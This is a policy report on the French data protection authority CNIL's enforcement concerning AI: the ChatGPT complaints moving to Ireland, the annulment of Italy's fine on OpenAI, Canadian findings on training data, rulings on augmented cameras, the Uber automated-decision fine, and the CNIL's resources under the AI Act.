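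The CNIL partly separates its support for companies from enforcement. Different directorates handle legal support and inspections, and a committee chaired by someone other than the CNIL's president decides on fines. But the CNIL's president chose the sandbox winners and issues the formal notices that order organisations to correct a breach.

The CNIL has since fined France Travail, which took part in the sandbox, €5 million over a data breach that affected an estimated 36.8 million people, according to Digital Watch's *French public office hit with €5 million CNIL fine*. The fine concerned the security of the employment service's records, not the training adviser that the CNIL had helped to design.

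## Inspections and the complaints against ChatGPT

The France Travail fine was part of the CNIL's ordinary work on data security. The 2023 plan set three priorities for AI inspections: the complaints against OpenAI, augmented cameras, and the use of AI to fight fraud. The CNIL has since published decisions on cameras, but apparently none on OpenAI or benefit fraud.

### The French complaints and the move to Ireland

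By mid-April 2023 the CNIL had received five complaints about ChatGPT and opened a procedure. Several other authorities also had cases, which the EDPB's task force was supposed to coordinate. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the task force's May 2024 report contained only "preliminary views" because the national investigations were "still ongoing". The task force did, however, rule out technical impossibility as an excuse for a breach.

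By then OpenAI had changed who could decide these cases. ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* reports that the company opened a Dublin office in September 2023 and told European users that its Irish subsidiary would become responsible for their data on 15 February 2024. On that date the Irish Data Protection Commission formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, whose complaint had started a Polish investigation, objected that the American headquarters still made the real decisions about the product.

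The one-stop shop now applied. A case that the CNIL had already begun would move to Ireland as follows:

1. Before February 2024, OpenAI has no recognised establishment in the EU, so the CNIL can investigate and fine it alone.
2. Recognition of the Irish subsidiary makes the Irish authority the lead authority.
3. The CNIL sends its file to Ireland if it has not yet taken a final decision. An EDPB opinion of 2019 provides for this transfer.
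4. The Irish authority investigates and submits a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, including the CNIL.
5. If they cannot agree, the EDPB settles the dispute, and its decision binds the Irish authority.

Nobody disputes that this applies to an ongoing breach. The complaint by David Libeau, who found personal information about himself in ChatGPT, may concern one. Zoé Vilain's complaint is harder to classify because it concerned the lack of a privacy policy at sign-up, and OpenAI had improved its notices before the Irish establishment had any legal standing. European authorities and courts disagree about who can punish a breach that ended before the move.

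The CNIL does not appear to have disclosed what happened to the five French complaints, including whether its inspectors questioned OpenAI, what they found or where the file is now. In the Italian case described below, OpenAI told the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, that several European authorities had sent their files to Ireland. The most likely explanation for the CNIL's silence is therefore that it did the same. It would have had little reason to object to a transfer, since it and the Swedish authority had requested the 2019 opinion.

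The CNIL could clearly have decided the case alone for nine months after publishing its plan, until February 2024. It published its first draft how-to sheets in that time, but no decision on OpenAI. Even the Garante, which moved faster than any other authority, had not reached a decision by then.

### Italy's fine and its annulment

On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It upheld three of its four objections from 2023: OpenAI had no legal basis for training, informed people poorly and did not check ages. OpenAI had also failed to notify the Garante of the March 2023 data breach and to run an information campaign the Garante had ordered that April. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

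OpenAI challenged the Garante's decision on ten grounds. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* explains that the court ruled only on the first ground, which was that the Garante no longer had the power to impose the penalty. PPC Land's *How Europe’s AI privacy rules are being gamed* adds that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR.

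The Garante had tried to respect the one-stop shop by sending the continuing breaches to Ireland and keeping those it considered complete before 15 February 2024. It relied on a passage in the 2019 opinion which stated that the questions at issue "mainly" concerned continuing breaches. The Tribunale di Roma replied that "mainly" does not exclude completed breaches, and that the word only reflects the greater likelihood of a company moving during a long breach than a short one. The court looked instead at whether the authority had already taken its final decision. The Garante had lawfully opened formal proceedings in January 2024, less than three weeks before the recognition, but after the recognition it should have transferred the whole case.

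Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, find this unconvincing. The Irish authority gets its power from OpenAI's establishment in Ireland, so they doubt it can punish conduct that ended before that establishment existed. If they are right about Ireland and the court is right about Italy, no authority can punish what OpenAI did at ChatGPT's launch. A company under investigation could also escape a fine by opening an EU office a month before the decision. They suggest the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the point.

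The judgment doesn't bind the CNIL or the French courts, but OpenAI could cite it against any French fine for the launch period, including one for the missing privacy policy. The page that held the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) now has only a notice that the authority has "temporarily removed" the decision because of the judgment. The notice mentions no appeal, and none appears to be public.

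### What happened to complaints elsewhere

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has closed at least one complaint about ChatGPT. Its *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes how a person asked OpenAI in June 2023 for a copy of all their personal data used in training, and complained to the Dutch authority that October. The file reached Ireland in April 2024, and the Irish authority first wrote to OpenAI about it in September.

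OpenAI replied that its training data had no index of people, so it could search for a specific identifier, such as an e-mail address, but could not find everything the data contained about someone. It found no trace of the complainant's address, and promised to filter their verified data out of future training and not to train on content from their account. The complainant had already written that they were dissatisfied with OpenAI's first reply. After this second reply, the authority asked for any remaining objections within a set time, heard nothing, and treated the complaint as resolved and withdrawn. It closed the file in May 2025, 19 months after the complaint, without deciding whether the training had been lawful.

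The Austrian campaign group noyb complained in April 2024 about false personal information in ChatGPT's answers. The group's case page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows that the Austrian authority tried to reach a settlement and then treated the case as one for Ireland to handle, although noyb had asked it not to apply the one-stop shop. The complaint reached an Irish complaints unit in January 2025 and was still pending late that year.

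Canada's authorities did reach conclusions about the training itself. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), published on 6 May with the offices of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. More than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from crawling publicly accessible sources, including social media and discussion forums. The four offices accepted that developing ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose, but found the collection too broad for that purpose. OpenAI had removed duplicates and some kinds of site, such as pornographic ones, but this did not do enough to keep out health details, political views or information about children.

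The federal, Alberta and British Columbia offices also found that OpenAI had no valid consent for the scraping. People who posted online could not reasonably have expected this use of their posts. The three offices criticised the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had tested its models on subjects such as mathematics and history but had not assessed whether they were generally right about people.

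The Canadian offices found OpenAI's practice on access to training data inadequate, while the Irish authority judged much the same practice differently. OpenAI told the Canadian offices that it gave people only data it could link to them with certainty. Someone with a common name might learn only that the name appeared somewhere in the data.

A French complainant could not directly apply these findings in a GDPR case. The finding on consent matters less under the GDPR, which also accepts legitimate interest as a legal basis, but the finding of excessive collection rests on a standard similar to the GDPR's requirement of necessity. Canada's investigation shows that regulators can investigate how a large language model was trained and reach a conclusion. In Europe, it has been difficult to find an authority with both the power and the will to do so.

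### Has guidance outrun enforcement?

Theodore Christakis, one of the two critics of the Rome judgment, made a broader argument the day after it in an article for the Cross-Border Data Forum. He points out that European authorities have put great energy into guidance on scraping and training, but that their only final decision on the launch of generative AI was the Italian one, since annulled. He suspects that several national investigations were absorbed or frozen because of OpenAI's establishment in Ireland. He also wonders whether the authorities have come under political pressure not to harm innovation, though he offers no direct evidence of this.

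Christakis also gives evidence against his own argument. Italy's temporary limitation on ChatGPT in 2023 led OpenAI to change the service within weeks. In June 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. When Meta went ahead almost a year later, it gave people clearer notices and a better way to object, removed identifying details from the data and filtered the output. In August 2024 the same authority took X to the Irish High Court for using public posts to train Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and X agreed to stop permanently.

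These results are substantial, and probably did more for users than a €15 million fine would have. But each company settled with a regulator on terms specific to that company, so other developers learned little about what the law requires of them. The pressure came from Italy, which acted before OpenAI had an Irish establishment, and from Ireland, which acted as the lead authority. The CNIL does not appear in any of the examples. It could have acted when Italy did, but it cannot take Ireland's role as lead authority. The case for its approach therefore has to rest on the quality of its guidance and on whether companies follow it without the threat of an enforcement decision.

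### Cameras in streets and schools

French police forces and municipalities operate the cameras, so no foreign authority could take over the cases about them. In November 2023 the investigative news site Disclose reported that the national police had been searching video footage with software from the Israeli company BriefCam. The CNIL inspected the interior ministry's services and a number of municipalities, and in December 2024 it issued several formal notices, which carry no fine. One of them was addressed to the ministry.

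The city of Nice wanted to use an algorithm to analyse images from cameras at school entrances and detect vehicles stopped there illegally. On 15 May 2025 the CNIL concluded that this was unlawful, and Nice took the matter to the Council of State. According to the CNIL's annual report, the court rejected the city's challenge on 30 January 2026. French law allows a city to film its streets but doesn't permit systematic, automated analysis of the images.

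That reasoning applies well beyond Nice. The purpose was modest and the software was looking for vehicles, but the city still needed a law that allowed the analysis. A city that wants to detect fights or abandoned bags also needs parliament to authorise the use, as it did for the Olympic experiment. The ruling also strengthened the CNIL's 2022 position on augmented cameras, because the highest administrative court now supports the position's central point about public streets.

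In 2025, the CNIL also reminded shops of the rules for augmented cameras at self-service tills. That year, it found that cameras that estimate the age of tobacconists' customers were neither necessary nor proportionate, partly because tobacconists must ask for proof of age anyway.

### Algorithms against benefit fraud

An anti-fraud algorithm typically compares claimants' files with past cases and gives each claimant a risk score to help staff decide whom to check. If it gives high scores to people with irregular incomes, staff may check them far more often than others, even if most have done nothing wrong. The CNIL had good reason to put such systems on its list for 2023.

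The CNIL does not appear to have published the names of the bodies it inspected or any results. It often closes inspections without publicity, so some may have taken place, but claimants cannot tell whether the scoring systems passed, failed or were never examined. Of the three priorities, this one has produced the least public information. French agencies run the systems, so the one-stop shop cannot explain the lack of published results.

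### What the CNIL fined in 2025

The CNIL appears to have been an active enforcer that year. It carried out 323 inspections, including 165 on site and 126 online. It issued 143 formal notices and 83 sanctions, with fines totaling €486.8 million, compared with €55.2 million in 2024.

Very little of this money had to do with AI. Fines of €325 million against Google and €150 million against the fashion retailer Shein make up almost 98% of the total. Both companies had broken the French rules on cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors, and Google had also shown advertisements among users' e-mails without their consent. The one-stop shop does not apply to the cookie rules, which come from a separate EU directive, so the CNIL could fine Shein's Irish subsidiary directly. It would have to send a GDPR case against OpenAI's Irish subsidiary to the Irish regulator.

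The other large groups of sanctions were for weak security, constantly filming employees, not answering individuals' requests and ignoring letters from the CNIL. The inspection priorities for 2025 were mobile apps, the cybersecurity of local authorities, prison data and the right to erasure, and did not include AI.

### Six years for Uber's drivers

The Uber case shows that another country's authority may lead the investigation of a French complaint. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to the CNIL on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and added to the complaint in 2021, according to the CNIL's *Décisions automatisées*. The Dutch authority led the investigation, with the CNIL's support, because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

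Uber's software automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Drivers with persistently low ratings permanently lost their accounts and their income from Uber. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* states that the conduct lasted from 2018 to 2022 and broke the GDPR's restriction on fully automated decisions. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) calls the August 2026 fine the second largest under European privacy law. Uber has appealed.

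The case had taken six years and was still not over. At the same pace, the ChatGPT complaints of April 2023 would be decided in 2029, long after OpenAI had replaced the models they concern. But the fine shows that a transferred complaint can still lead to a large penalty. An EU regulation of November 2025 changes the procedure for cross-border complaints, including the rights of complainants and the way authorities cooperate, but it only applies from April 2027.

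### New tasks under the AI Act

The CNIL may soon have more to inspect. The French government has chosen it for four roles in regulating AI:

- It remains the data protection authority for algorithms that use personal data.
- It would check that nobody uses the AI systems that the AI Act prohibits.
- As an authority for fundamental rights, it can raise the alarm about high-risk systems. France officially designated it for this in 2025.
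- It would supervise the market for many high-risk systems, including those used in biometrics, employment, migration and law enforcement.

Parliament was still examining the full scheme when the CNIL published its annual report in May 2026. The fourth role is the largest and the least familiar, because it involves supervising products on a market as well as the use of people's data. The role may also start late. DWF's *Newsletter Tech / Data* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the EU's member states backed postponing the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

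The extra time would help, because the CNIL's resources have hardly grown. The CNIL expected ten new posts in 2025 and received six. Three of the six went to complaints, inspections and sanctions, and none went to the AI department. Complaints rose by more than 10% in a year. For 2026 the CNIL received no new posts. Salaries take about 86% of its budget, and fixed running costs leave about €500,000 a year for innovative projects.
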